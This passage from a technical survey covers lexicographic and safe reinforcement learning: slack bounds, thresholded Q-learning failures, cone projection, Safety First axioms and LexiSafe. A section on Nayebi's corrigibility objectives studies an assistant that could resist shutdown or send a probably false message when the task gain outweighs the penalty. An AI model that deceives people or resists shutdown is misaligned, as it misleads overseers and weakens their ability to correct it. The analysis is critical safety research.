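When several requirements conflict, the order also determines which one to compromise on. *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan, 2022) gives the example of a car that puts safety first, traffic rules second and comfort third. If another driver ignores the car's right of way, the car has to wait even though the rules allow it to go.

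Tercan and Prabhu point out that a designer could find the best policy under this order with ordinary constrained algorithms. The designer imposes the first threshold, then adds the next, and continues until the agent cannot meet them all. This means solving at most one constrained problem per objective, or fewer with a binary search. But Tercan warns that in training it is hard to tell an impossible problem from one that the agent is slow to learn.

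### Slack relative to the best attainable value

Wray and colleagues instead let each objective fall below its best attainable value by a set amount, called the slack, to improve the next objective. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, "arrive within 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "take at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest route" is a slack.

In the lexicographic MDP of Wray and colleagues, the priority order can also depend on the state. They apply the model to a car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is attentive, the car minimises travel time, with a slack of 10 seconds that it can use to reach main roads. When the driver is tired, it minimises fatigue first. On a map of central Boston, the resulting policy took a direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer, self-driven route when the driver was tired.

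On a New York map with 3,608 states, the method took only about 12% longer than a weighted sum (about 16,200 seconds against 14,500), and a graphics processor reduced its time to 526 seconds. However, the proof that it converges when the priority order depends on the state needs the extra assumption that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use the same kind of model to limit negative side effects, which an agent can cause when its model leaves out part of the real world. Their agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, which reduced the impact of those side effects in three test domains.

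### Slack per decision and slack per policy

A slack can apply to the whole policy or to each decision. Suppose a robot makes twenty decisions in a run, and at each one accepts an extra 0.01 chance of an error that the safest action would avoid. The probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. A designer who meant 0.01 as the slack for the whole policy would get about eighteen times the intended risk.

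Algorithms that filter actions need an allowance for each decision, so Wray and colleagues derive one from the total slack δ. If each action may be up to η worse than the best one, the total loss is at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

so an allowance of η = (1 − γ)δ keeps the whole policy within δ. This is the bound that Skalse and colleagues later proved for their own filter, solved for the allowance.

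With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the allowance is 0.005. For an undiscounted risk, the allowance is zero, which restores the strict order. If a run has at most twenty decisions, the designer can instead divide the slack equally and allow 0.0025 per decision.

The scaling guarantees that the policy stays within the slack, but not that it is the best policy within the slack. Suppose the only dangerous decision in the robot's run is how to cross one street, and that crossing at the lights adds 0.04 to the risk but saves a lot of time. Crossing there would stay within the total slack of 0.05, but the robot takes the footbridge because the rule allows only 0.0025 for each decision and reserves the rest for nineteen others that don't need it.

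Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst case that designers can relax in practice. Tercan and Prabhu find that allowances small enough for the guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. They cite Pineda and colleagues' observation that ignoring the bound gives up the guarantee but can still produce useful policies. For a safety limit, a designer who ignores the bound has to measure the total risk after training. A constrained MDP with a risk limit δ above the lowest attainable risk avoids this problem because it applies the slack to the whole policy.

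### Thresholded Q-learning and its errors

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning applies Gábor and colleagues' idea to individual actions. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each objective and clips all but the last at their thresholds. It then filters the actions one objective at a time, like the value-based agents of Skalse and colleagues. Unlike those agents, it uses no tolerance, so only the actions with the highest value pass each stage.

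Clipping during learning introduces a bias, as Li and Czarnecki found when they used the method for urban driving. Suppose the safety reward is −1 for an error, the threshold is −0.1, and an action causes an error in the next step with probability 0.1. Its true value of −0.1 meets the threshold. But if the agent clips each observed result, it records −0.1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.19. The action therefore ranks below a perfectly safe one. In this example, any risk above zero would put an action below the safe one, so the threshold makes no difference.

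Li and Czarnecki therefore kept the learned values unclipped and filtered actions only when the agent acts, using slack instead of a threshold. But this kind of filtering can also fail. Suppose a robot has to cross two streets, each with a collision risk of 0.08 if it crosses directly and 0.01 if it crosses at the lights, and its threshold allows a total risk of 0.1. At the first street, the estimate for crossing directly assumes the safest behaviour afterwards, which gives 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.01, or about 0.089. This is below the threshold, so the robot crosses directly. At the second street, the remaining risk of crossing directly is 0.08, so it does so again. Its total risk is about 0.154, which exceeds the threshold.

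The robot's state doesn't record what it did at the first street, even though that determines whether it may cross the second one directly. Tercan and Prabhu trace the method's failures to this kind of dependence on the past. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action from the best value in the next state. This equation does not hold for the thresholded order.

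Vamplew and colleagues had already shown that the method fails when a higher-priority objective gives rewards before the end of a run, because it ignores rewards already received. Safety costs that add up during a run are rewards of this kind. Tercan addresses this by including the remaining budget in the state. In his example, a driver has a fixed allowance for tolls, and the state consists of the current city and the money left. This turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with one reward, for which standard algorithms converge. With several budgets, though, the designer must first find out which ones the agent can meet together.

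### A maze that the agent never leaves

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure, which occurs when the first priority is to reach a goal. In their three-by-three maze, the agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and has to reach the middle of the top row, which earns a reward of 1. Its second priority is to avoid penalty squares, which fill the middle row except for the right square. The best route goes around them in four steps: right, up, up, left. The table gives the first-priority values of four actions with γ = 0.9, assuming the agent takes the quickest route afterwards.

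| Position | Action | Steps to the goal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Up, onto a penalty square | 2 | 0.90 |
| Start | Right, around the penalty squares | 4 | 0.73 |
| Top right corner | Left, into the goal | 1 | 1.00 |
| Top right corner | Right, into the wall | 2 | 0.90 |

The slack has to be at least 0.171 to permit the detour at the start, but below 0.1 to rule out driving into the wall in the corner. With a slack of 0.18, both actions in the corner pass the filter and neither incurs a penalty, so the agent may drive into the wall forever. With a slack of 0.05, the agent crosses the penalty square. Tercan calculates that a single slack could satisfy both conditions only if γ were below 0.62, but designers usually set γ close to 1.

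An absolute threshold does no better. If it is 1, only the final move reaches it, so everywhere else the agent hurries to the goal and ignores the penalties. If it is lower, all the actions near the goal may meet it, and the agent has no reason to finish. The method worked in earlier experiments where the second objective was to save time, since that also gave the agent a reason to reach the goal. A drone whose first priority is to reach a landing site, and whose second is to avoid noise on the way, would not have that extra incentive.

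The agent stays in the corner because it values driving into the wall as if it would turn back immediately afterwards. Tercan tried updating the values with the action the agent would actually choose. The value of driving into the wall then falls as the agent keeps choosing it, until the action no longer passes the filter. The agent goes left, the value recovers, and the action passes again. This cycle resembles the one Lee and colleagues found with risk limits. A buffer can stop the oscillation, but the policy the agent settles on depends on the initial values.

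### Projecting the gradient onto a cone

Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the policy's parameters directly, so it needs no optimal value function. The agent improves the first objective until it reaches its threshold, then turns to the next. It changes the direction of each update so that the objectives already satisfied should not fall.

Like the LPPG-RL method of Qiu and colleagues, this method projects the task gradient onto the directions that don't conflict with safety. The projected gradient may be at right angles to the safety gradient, and then safety stays the same only for an infinitely small step. For example, suppose safety is −(x² + y²) and the policy is at x = 1, y = 0, where safety is −1. A step of 0.1 in the y direction is at right angles to the safety gradient, but it lowers safety to −1.01.

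Tercan and Prabhu therefore require the direction to lie within an angle of 90° − Δ of each satisfied objective's gradient. For each objective, the allowed directions form a cone. In the example, with Δ = 10°, a step of 0.1 along the edge of the cone raises safety to about −0.975. A larger Δ makes the steps more cautious and slows progress on the task. If no direction lies in all the cones, the algorithm stops.

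They prove that, with small enough steps, the algorithm raises the current objective without lowering the satisfied ones until it can make no further cautious progress. The proof requires smooth, concave objectives, which have no separate local peaks. The value of a neural network policy generally lacks this property, and the agent has to estimate its gradients from noisy episodes.

A more basic problem for rare errors is that the published training algorithm estimates both the gradients and the current level of each objective from a single episode. With a safety reward of −1 for an error that ends the run, an episode scores either 0 or −1, so all thresholds between them lead to the same updates. If the policy's risk is 0.05, 19 episodes in 20 contain no error. In those episodes, safety appears satisfied and its estimated gradient is zero, so the projection does not protect it. To fix this,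 a designer would have to average over many episodes before each update.

### Results in mazes and a fruit tree

Tercan and Prabhu first tested the algorithm on a maze where avoiding penalty squares came first and saving time second. The safest route takes 11 steps, while the fastest takes 5 but crosses a square with a penalty of 5. The target was a compromise route that takes 9 steps and crosses a square with a penalty of 4. No weighted sum selects this route, for the same reason that none selects the delivery robot's policy D. Seven of ten training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes.

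A second maze had the same priority order as the three-by-three maze, with reaching the goal first and avoiding penalties second. Four of ten runs reached the same standard. In one successful run, the agent initially reached the goal less often as it learned to avoid penalties. Tercan attributes this to the agent trying out policies that do nothing.

Tercan and Prabhu left thresholded Q-learning out of both sets of results because they had already argued that it fails on such tasks. They did compare the methods on a tree with 32 leaves, each holding a fruit with six nutrient values. Thresholded Q-learning and projection with Δ = 0 both failed to find the desired fruit. With a suitable Δ, the new algorithm found it, in results averaged over three runs. The cone therefore seems to matter, but the tasks are small, and a method that misses its target in six runs out of ten is not yet reliable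 enough for safety.

### Reusing learned components with continuous actions

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* keeps the action filter and extends it to continuous actions. For each higher-priority task i, the method defines an indicator cᵢ(s, a) that is 1 if the action's Q-value is within a tolerance εᵢ of the best in that state, and 0 otherwise. With n tasks, the combined value of an action is

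Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s, a) + Qₙ(s, a).

Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 is treated as minus infinity, a permitted action keeps its value for the last task, and a forbidden action can never be chosen over a permitted one. The combined value is a single number only because it is allowed to be infinite. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which no ordinary scalar reward can represent the preferences.

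The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). At the kerb in the previous section, a tolerance of 0.01 on safety excluded the direct crossing and left two options, the lights (task value 6) and the footbridge (task value 3). The robot would use the lights with probability 0.95 and the footbridge with probability 0.05.

A robot arm has too many possible movements to check one by one, so the method draws candidate actions from the policies already learned for the higher-priority tasks, discards those that fail the filter and weights the rest by exp(Qₙ). It trains these policies with soft Q-learning, which also rewards randomness and so finds many nearly optimal actions. More actions then remain available for the lower-priority tasks.

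Because each task has its own Q-function, a designer can train the tasks separately and combine them later. In a two-dimensional test, an agent had to reach a goal at the top of the map without touching an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Combining the learned functions without further training, the agent never collided, but it sometimes got trapped inside the U because its values for reaching the goal came from an agent that could drive straight through the obstacle.

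Further training corrected this, even without new interaction. The agent reused the data recorded when it first learned to reach the goal, and updated the task values using only permitted actions. It learned to drive out of the obstacle and around it, and its average return was comparable to that of a path-planning algorithm.

The paper also compares the method with five baselines, including standard algorithms that stay close to the previously learned safe policy and a version that replaces the filter with a penalty. All the methods that learned obstacle avoidance first had mastered it before starting the second task. Only prioritised soft Q-decomposition then kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal. It earned less task reward than some baselines, which took shortcuts through the obstacle.

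In a simulation of a robot arm with nine-dimensional actions, the combined agent stayed out of a forbidden region before any further training and then improved at reaching its target. A baseline that added the two Q-functions moved through the region.

The result of zero collisions holds only after the agent has learned what to avoid. It learns the first task without restrictions, so it may collide many times at that stage. The filter also relies on the safety estimates. It applies the tolerance separately in each state, so small permitted losses can add up over a run. The paper suggests choosing the tolerance by inspecting the Q-values in important states and excluding the actions the designer does not want. This works for an action that is clearly dangerous by itself, but it doesn't measure the total risk of many slightly dangerous ones.

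## When a safety priority cannot be written as one number: the axioms of lexicographic decision processes

Giving forbidden actions a value of minus infinity reduces a priority order to one number per action, but no finite penalty has quite the same effect. Shakerinava and colleagues start from a designer's choices between uncertain outcomes and derive what kind of reward could represent them, and when an ordinary reward cannot.

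### The four axioms of expected utility

The theory they build on comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. For the delivery robot, an outcome is a complete run, so each policy produces a lottery over runs. The theory places four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
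- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: if p is better than q, then a coin toss between p and r is better than the same coin toss between q and r.
- Continuity: if p is better than q, and q better than r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, whose expected value ranks all lotteries.

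A reward for each step requires a fifth axiom, because the utility of a run must be a sum over its steps. Under the axiom Bowling and colleagues add, putting the same step in front of two runs must shrink the difference in their utility by a factor γ, which may depend on the step. The five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for a reward that depends only on the latest step.

In 1954, Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, expected utility still ranks lotteries, but the utility is a vector and the comparison is lexicographic. Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem for vectors of finite length. A finite length is always enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but not always when there are infinitely many, such as event sequences of any length. Their main result needs only two components, so it is not affected by this limitation.

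### Safety First

Shakerinava and colleagues introduce an outcome o†, which stands for a critical safety failure. Their Safety First axiom requires that, for any safe lotteries p and q and any ε above zero,

ε·o† + (1 − ε)·p ≺ q

where ≺ means "is worse than". Suppose that p is a day with ten deliveries and q is a day with none. If the ten deliveries carry a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal collision, the day with none is better.

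Such preferences violate continuity whenever one safe lottery p is better than another, q:

1. The order is p ≻ q ≻ o†, so continuity requires a mixture αp + (1 − α)o† that is exactly as good as q.
2. For every α below 1, the axiom makes the mixture worse than q.
3. For α = 1, the mixture is p itself, which is better than q.

Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity among the safe outcomes, so an ordinary utility u′ can still trade deliveries against time or electricity. They then split every lottery into its probability of safety, α, and a lottery p over safe outcomes. If two lotteries differ in α, Safety First favours the safer one. If α is the same, independence removes the shared chance of o† from the comparison, and u′ decides. The resulting utility is

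u = ( α − 1, α·u′(p) ).

The first component is minus the risk, −ρ. Suppose a lottery leads to o† with probability 1/3, to a safe outcome worth 4 with probability 1/2, and to a safe outcome worth 8 with probability 1/6. The probability of safety is 2/3 and the expected utility given safety is 5, so u = (−1/3, 2/3 × 5) = (−1/3, 10/3).

This utility gives o† the value (−1, 0), but the 0 is a convention. The designer could replace it with −50 or −5,000,000 without changing any preference, because the second component matters only between lotteries with equal risk, and the change would lower that component by the same amount in both. The designer therefore never has to decide how bad a collision is on the scale of the second component.

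### Task reward that counts only in safe runs

Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness to get from whole runs to single steps. This axiom requires that past events not change the designer's preferences about the future, except that some events end the run. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) showed that with a scalar utility, the axiom gives each step a reward and a factor that multiplies the future return. The 2025 paper extends this result to vectors.

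With Safety First, an unsafe event ends the run with utility (−1, 0), and a safe final event e has utility (0, r(e)). For any other event e, followed by a sequence τ, the components are

u₁(e, τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e, τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ).

If τ is still uncertain, 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. Suppose the robot delivers a parcel worth 10 and then drives home, which earns nothing and has a collision risk of 0.1. The delivery adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the second component. An agent with a risk critic could apply the formula by multiplying each task reward by its estimate of the probability that the run stays safe from the next state on.

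In the usual reward vector, the delivery would count as 10 whatever happened afterwards. This difference can change which of two equally risky policies is chosen. Suppose policies X and Y both have a risk of 0.1. X earns 5 in a safe run and 20 before the collision in a failed one, while Y earns 6 in a safe run and nothing in a failed one. With the usual vector, X has a task value of 6.5 and Y has 5.4, so X ranks higher. Under Safety First, X's value falls to 4.5 while Y's stays at 5.4, so Y ranks higher.

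Schmid and colleagues used a similar convention when they stopped counting the cost of failed runs. This convention suits failures that make everything else irrelevant, but it suits a minor collision less well, since parcels delivered before the collision have still arrived. The two-component utility also treats all critical failures as equally bad, so it cannot rank one death as better than two. Hausner's theorem allows more components for such distinctions, but the designer then has to rank the kinds of harm.

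### A policy that is best from every start

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a condition on discounting, every finite lexicographic MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Their proof filters actions as Skalse and colleagues do, but with exact values and no tolerance. All policies that use only the actions left by the first filter are equally good on the first component, so choosing the best of them on the second component is an ordinary MDP problem. The proof repeats this step for each further component.

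A constrained MDP may have no such policy, because its solution can require randomisation and depend on where the process starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom. Lexicographic preferences satisfy this axiom and violate only continuity, whereas a constraint can violate both, as Bowling and colleagues had shown.

For example, suppose the delivery robot can follow policy A, with value 10 and risk 0.20, or policy B, with value 7 and risk 0.05, and the average risk must not exceed 0.10. Only B meets the limit, so B is better than A. Now suppose there are no parcels on half of all days, and on those days the robot stays at the depot with value 0 and risk 0. Following A on the other days gives an average risk of 0.10 and an average value of 5, while following B gives 0.025 and 3.5. Both policies now meet the limit and A has the higher value, so A is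 better than B.

The days with parcels are unchanged, but the limit now favours the policy that is four times as dangerous on those days. This reversal violates independence and explains why the solution depends on the starting distribution. A lexicographic order ranks B first in both cases.

The same limit violates continuity, because no mixture of A and B is exactly as good as staying at the depot. Staying at the depot is worse than B but better than A, which breaks the limit. A mixture that follows B with probability at least 2/3 meets the limit and has a value of at least 7. With a lower probability of B, the mixture breaks the limit.

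### The missing discount on safety

The theorem about optimal policies has a gap. It assumes that, in every component, the factor that carries future utility back to the present is below 1. Written with a matrix, the formula for a non-terminal event is

u(e, τ) = (0, r(e)) + Γ(e)·u(τ), where Γ(e) has the rows (1, 0) and (r(e), γ(e)).

The diagonal entries are 1 for safety and γ(e) for the task. The safety entry violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem as stated does not cover the paper's own safety model.

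Discounting the risk slightly would satisfy the theorem but contradict the axioms, since the paper's derivation requires this entry to be exactly 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a collision that is sure to happen after 100 steps would count as better than a 50 per cent chance of one now.

The proof works without discounting if every policy ends the run with probability 1, because undiscounted sums in a finite MDP then have the properties it needs. The convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues also allows certain termination in place of discounting. Similarly, Pitis (2019) shows in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that the preferences of an MDP satisfy his axioms for sequential choice either with a fixed discount factor below 1 or, without discounting, in tasks that end.

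For the two-component safety model, a task factor γ(e) that is always below 1 is also enough, because errors can only add to the risk. Suppose the agent always picks an action that keeps the lowest attainable risk within reach. After any number of steps, this lowest risk equals the probability of an error so far plus the expected lowest risk from then on. Since the expected future risk cannot be negative, the probability of an error so far never exceeds the lowest attainable risk. Every such policy is therefore as safe as possible, and choosing the one that performs best on the task is an ordinary discounted problem.

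This argument fails when the first priority is to reach a goal. A robot standing next to its goal can always go there later, so waiting one more step never lowers its best attainable probability of success. If the last move earns a negative reward in the second component, waiting looks better at every step, and the robot never arrives. Such a task needs a deadline, a discount on the first component or some other guarantee that the run ends.

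### When a large penalty is enough

Violating continuity does not mean that a designer always needs a vector. With the robot's four policies, any penalty M above 125 ranks them C, B, D, A, which is the order of increasing risk. More generally, finitely many states and actions allow only finitely many deterministic policies, if each policy always takes the same action in the same state. A sufficient condition for matching the strict order among them is

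M > (highest value − lowest value) / (smallest nonzero difference in risk).

For the robot, this gives 8 / 0.04 = 200, more than the 125 it needs. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

The match no longer holds once policies can randomise. A mixture that follows A with probability 0.21 and C otherwise has a risk of 0.0499 and a value of 3.68. The strict order places it above B, whose risk is 0.05. A penalty does so only if M exceeds 3.32 / 0.0001, or 33,200, and a mixture with a risk closer to B's needs a larger M. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that no scalar reward on states and actions orders all policies as a lexicographic objective does, apart from degenerate cases such as two rewards that rank all policies identically.

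They also show that any deterministic policy whose action depends only on the current state is optimal under some scalar reward. For the robot, C remains the best policy at any penalty above 125, with or without mixtures. Skalse and Abate still focus on the whole order of policies, because learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum in a complex environment. An agent that has not found C has to choose among worse policies, and the penalty may rank those incorrectly. In the example above, though, the "incorrect" ranking puts B ahead of the mixture, and many designers would agree with it, since B has nearly twice the value for an extra risk of 0.0001.

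A more practical problem is that the penalty does not transfer between environments, whereas the lexicographic utility stays the same in all of them. Suppose that in another town B has a risk of 0.011 instead of 0.05, while C still has 0.01 and the values are unchanged. With M = 200, B now scores 4.8 and C scores 0, so the robot chooses B. Strict priority would require a penalty above 5,000. For any finite M, there will be some town where a task gain g comes with an extra risk below g/M, and the robot will take the risk there.

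### Other goals that one reward cannot express

Strict priority is one of several goals that a scalar reward cannot express. Skalse and Abate prove that if a scalar reward can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards, some weighted sum of those rewards can too. A scalar reward therefore cannot rank policies by their worst component, and it usually cannot put safety first only up to a threshold. The exceptions are cases where the threshold has no effect, for example because every policy already meets it. Skalse and Abate also find that scalar rewards typically cannot express tasks that depend on what the agent could have done, such as "always be able to return to the depot".

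Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial order of policies or a partial order of trajectories, and prove that no reward can express some tasks of each kind. Suppose a robot can keep left or right in each state, and its choice does not affect where it goes next. Its designer accepts always keeping left or always keeping right, but not changing sides. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must rate left and right equally in every state, so changing sides is optimal too. A reward can rule out changing sides if the state includes the robot's previous side. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

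A lexicographic reward vector removes only some of the limits of a scalar reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward excludes goals that are incommensurable (they have no common measure) and goals that are incomparable (they cannot be ranked). A lexicographic vector needs no common measure for safety and deliveries, but it still satisfies completeness, which requires any two outcomes to be ranked or judged equal, so it cannot represent the preferences of a designer who cannot say which of two harms is worse.

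### Ranking several safety objectives for corrigible agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a priority order with four safety objectives above the task. A corrigible agent is one that people can correct or shut down. Nayebi adopts criteria for corrigibility from Soares and colleagues (2015). Under these criteria, the agent must shut down when asked, neither prevent nor cause a shutdown, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task.

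Nayebi studies a game in which an assistant can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. The person might not observe everything the assistant does, and vice versa. The table lists the five objectives, with weights chosen here to satisfy Nayebi's conditions when B = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting at once or switching off | 34 |
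| Access to the off switch | Minus the change in the expected chance that the switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other utilities | 21 |
| Task | Usefulness, between −B and B | 1 |

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five scores. The weights w₁ to w₅ must decrease and satisfy

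w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B·w₅, w₃ > w₄/2 + B·w₅ and w₄ > 2B·w₅/c

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. This is the penalty rule with several large penalties, so it satisfies continuity. Its priorities are reliable only if each violation lowers the expected score by some minimum amount, much as the penalty for the four delivery policies relied on a minimum difference in risk. With the example weights, a false message costs 44 and the task can gain at most 2, so a certain lie never pays. But a message with a 4 per cent chance of being false costs only 1.76 on average, and the assistant would send it for the full task gain. A strict order would forbid this whenever a certainly true message was available and the higher scores were equal.

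Nayebi also presents a proposition that no single reward can satisfy all the criteria across a class of environments. But it makes the strong assumptions that the reward is positive in catastrophic states and that the agent can replace all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any normal reward. The proposition therefore shows the danger of a badly specified reward more than a limit of scalar rewards, especially as Nayebi's own assistant maximises a single number.

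Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the optimal assistant waits for approval, preserves the off switch, sends only true messages and has minimal impact. A second theorem bounds the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step over several rounds when it has learned the scores with some error.

This second theorem applies only when the discount factor γ is below 1/9. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. One of the margins, c·w₄ − 2B·w₅, is less than w₄, while the four safety weights together exceed 4w₄, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1. Larger weights do not remove this limit, because they raise both sides of the inequality. At such a discount factor, a reward two rounds ahead counts for at most a little over 1 per cent of its value, so the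 theorem covers only extremely short-sighted assistants. The theorem's bound on the probability of a violation also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹ for T rounds, which exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. Unless the learning errors are minute, the bound is then above 1 and therefore uninformative.

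## Learning a priority ordering from recorded data: LexiSafe

Most of the agents described so far learn what is dangerous by causing errors. This is unacceptable in a chemical plant or a car in traffic, but operators of such systems often have records of past use. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, each with its state, action, next state, reward and cost. The agent never acts during training, so training causes no violations. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to learn a policy that puts safety before the task.

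### Why the policy has to stay close to the data

An offline agent can't try out its actions, so it can't discover that it has misjudged one, as an online agent eventually would. Suppose a delivery robot's records contain no diagonal crossing of a certain junction. The cost network still produces an estimate for that action, and if the estimate is 0 when the true risk is 0.3, the robot will prefer to cross diagonally. Searching for the lowest estimated cost tends to select actions whose cost the network has underestimated.

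In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out that a cost limit makes estimation errors more serious. In ordinary offline learning, small errors in reward estimates rarely matter much. With a cost limit, underestimating costs makes the policy too risky, and overestimating them makes it too cautious.

Offline methods therefore keep the policy π close to the behaviour policy π_β, the unknown policy or mixture of policies that produced the data. Yang and colleagues state the problem as

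maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d and D(π, π_β) ≤ δ,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Constrained policy optimisation uses a similar condition, but its trust region moves along with the current policy, whereas π_β never changes.

What the agent can learn thus depends on the recorded data. When Liu and colleagues removed low-cost, high-reward runs from the data for a group of robot tasks, the learned policies usually had higher costs and higher rewards.

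### Fitting the policy to cost, then to reward

LexiSafe builds on implicit Q-learning, which trains its value estimates only on recorded actions. For the cost, one network estimates Q_c(s, a), the future cost after action a in state s, and another estimates V_c(s), the future cost from the state. The first minimises the average of

( c + γV_c(s′) − Q_c(s, a) )²

over the recorded steps. The second minimises the squared difference between Q_c and V_c, with a weight of 0.7 where Q_c is higher and 0.3 where it is lower. If the records contain two actions equally often, with future costs of 0 and 1, V_c settles at 0.7 instead of 0.5. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. A second pair of networks estimates Q_r and V_r for the task reward in the same way, and there the asymmetry makes the estimate optimistic.

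The advantage A_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − V_c(s) is positive for actions that cost more than the state's estimate. In the first phase, the agent minimises

L₁ = −E[ exp(−β_c·A_c(s, a)) · ln π(a | s) ]

where the average is over recorded steps. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that cost less. In the second phase, the agent fine-tunes the same network by minimising

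L₂ = −E[ exp(β_r·A_r(s, a) − λ·A_c(s, a)) · ln π(a | s) ]

which favours high reward and, through the multiplier λ, low cost. The signs here are the consistent ones. One of the paper's equations for the cost phase lacks the minus inside the exponential and would favour the most dangerous actions, and its loss for the reward phase lacks the minus in front.

Both phases make better actions more likely rather than always choosing the best one. In the first phase, the policy that minimises L₁ multiplies the behaviour policy's probabilities by exp(−β_c·Q_c) and rescales them. Suppose half the crossings in the robot's records are direct, with a risk of 0.10, and half are at the lights, with a risk of 0.02. With β_c = 1, the value used in the experiments, the first phase raises the probability of using the lights from 0.50 to only 0.52. With β_c = 5, the highest value Yang and colleagues tried,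 it rises to 0.60. The effect is larger where costs add up over many steps, as in their benchmark tasks, but for a rare error this phase is far from strictly minimising risk.

### Forgetting the first phase

If the direct crossing has a task value of 8 and the crossing at the lights has 6, the second phase with β_r = 1 and λ = 0 gives the direct crossing a probability of 0.88. With enough training, the robot reaches this probability whatever it learned in the first phase, because the minimum of L₂ doesn't depend on where training starts. Researchers call such a loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. To make the two crossings equally likely again, λ has to reach 2/0.08, or 25. The second phase therefore preserves safety mainly through the multiplier, which acts like a penalty of λ/β_r per unit of risk.

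Like other Lagrangian methods, LexiSafe adjusts λ according to the measured cost, but Yang and colleagues measure this cost on batches of recorded data. If the budget is 20 and the recorded runs have an average cost of 30, λ keeps rising even after the policy has become safe, while if they average 15, λ stays at zero even if the new policy is dangerous. The version for several costs uses smoothed estimates from the cost networks, but these also reflect the recorded actions rather than the policy's own.

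The phases are also less clearly separated than the description suggests, because every training step in the published algorithm contains one update for cost and one for reward. With equal learning rates, the agent in effect fits the policy to the sum of the two weights, which is a compromise between the phases.

An earlier method by four of the same researchers keeps the reward phase from overwriting what the first phase learned. In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first train a network to generate low-cost actions resembling the recorded ones. They then freeze it and train a second network to choose the most rewarding of the actions the first is likely to generate. A badly trained generator would still produce dangerous actions. LexiSafe uses a single policy network, which is simpler but lacks this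 protection.

Forgetting also occurs when a safe agent moves on to a new task, and when developers fine-tune a language model after safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) addresses the language model case. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that agents trained with current safe methods tend to forget a lot, while methods designed to prevent forgetting often make agents less safe. In tests with a speed limit, the best compromise was a safe version of elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that were important for earlier tasks. It had the lowest safety cost but earned less reward.

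*SafeAdapt* (2026) goes further by calculating a region of network parameters within which the policy provably stays safe on the original task. If an update takes the parameters outside this region, the algorithm moves them back. In the paper's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation could both erase safe behaviour. The method has to check every safety-critical state, so it works only with finitely many states and actions. The region may also be too small for the agent to learn the new task well.

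### Collisions, traffic rules and comfort

When there are several ranked costs, LexiSafe has one phase for each cost and then a phase for the reward. By definition, each cost phase minimises its own cost among the policies that meet all earlier budgets, and keeps those that also meet its own budget for the next phase.

Suppose a car can follow one of four policies. It is allowed at most 2 collisions per 1,000 trips and at most 0.5 rule violations per trip, and the reward is comfort.

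| Policy | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Rule violations per trip | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 6 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Smooth | 2 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Slow | 1 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Evasive | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 |

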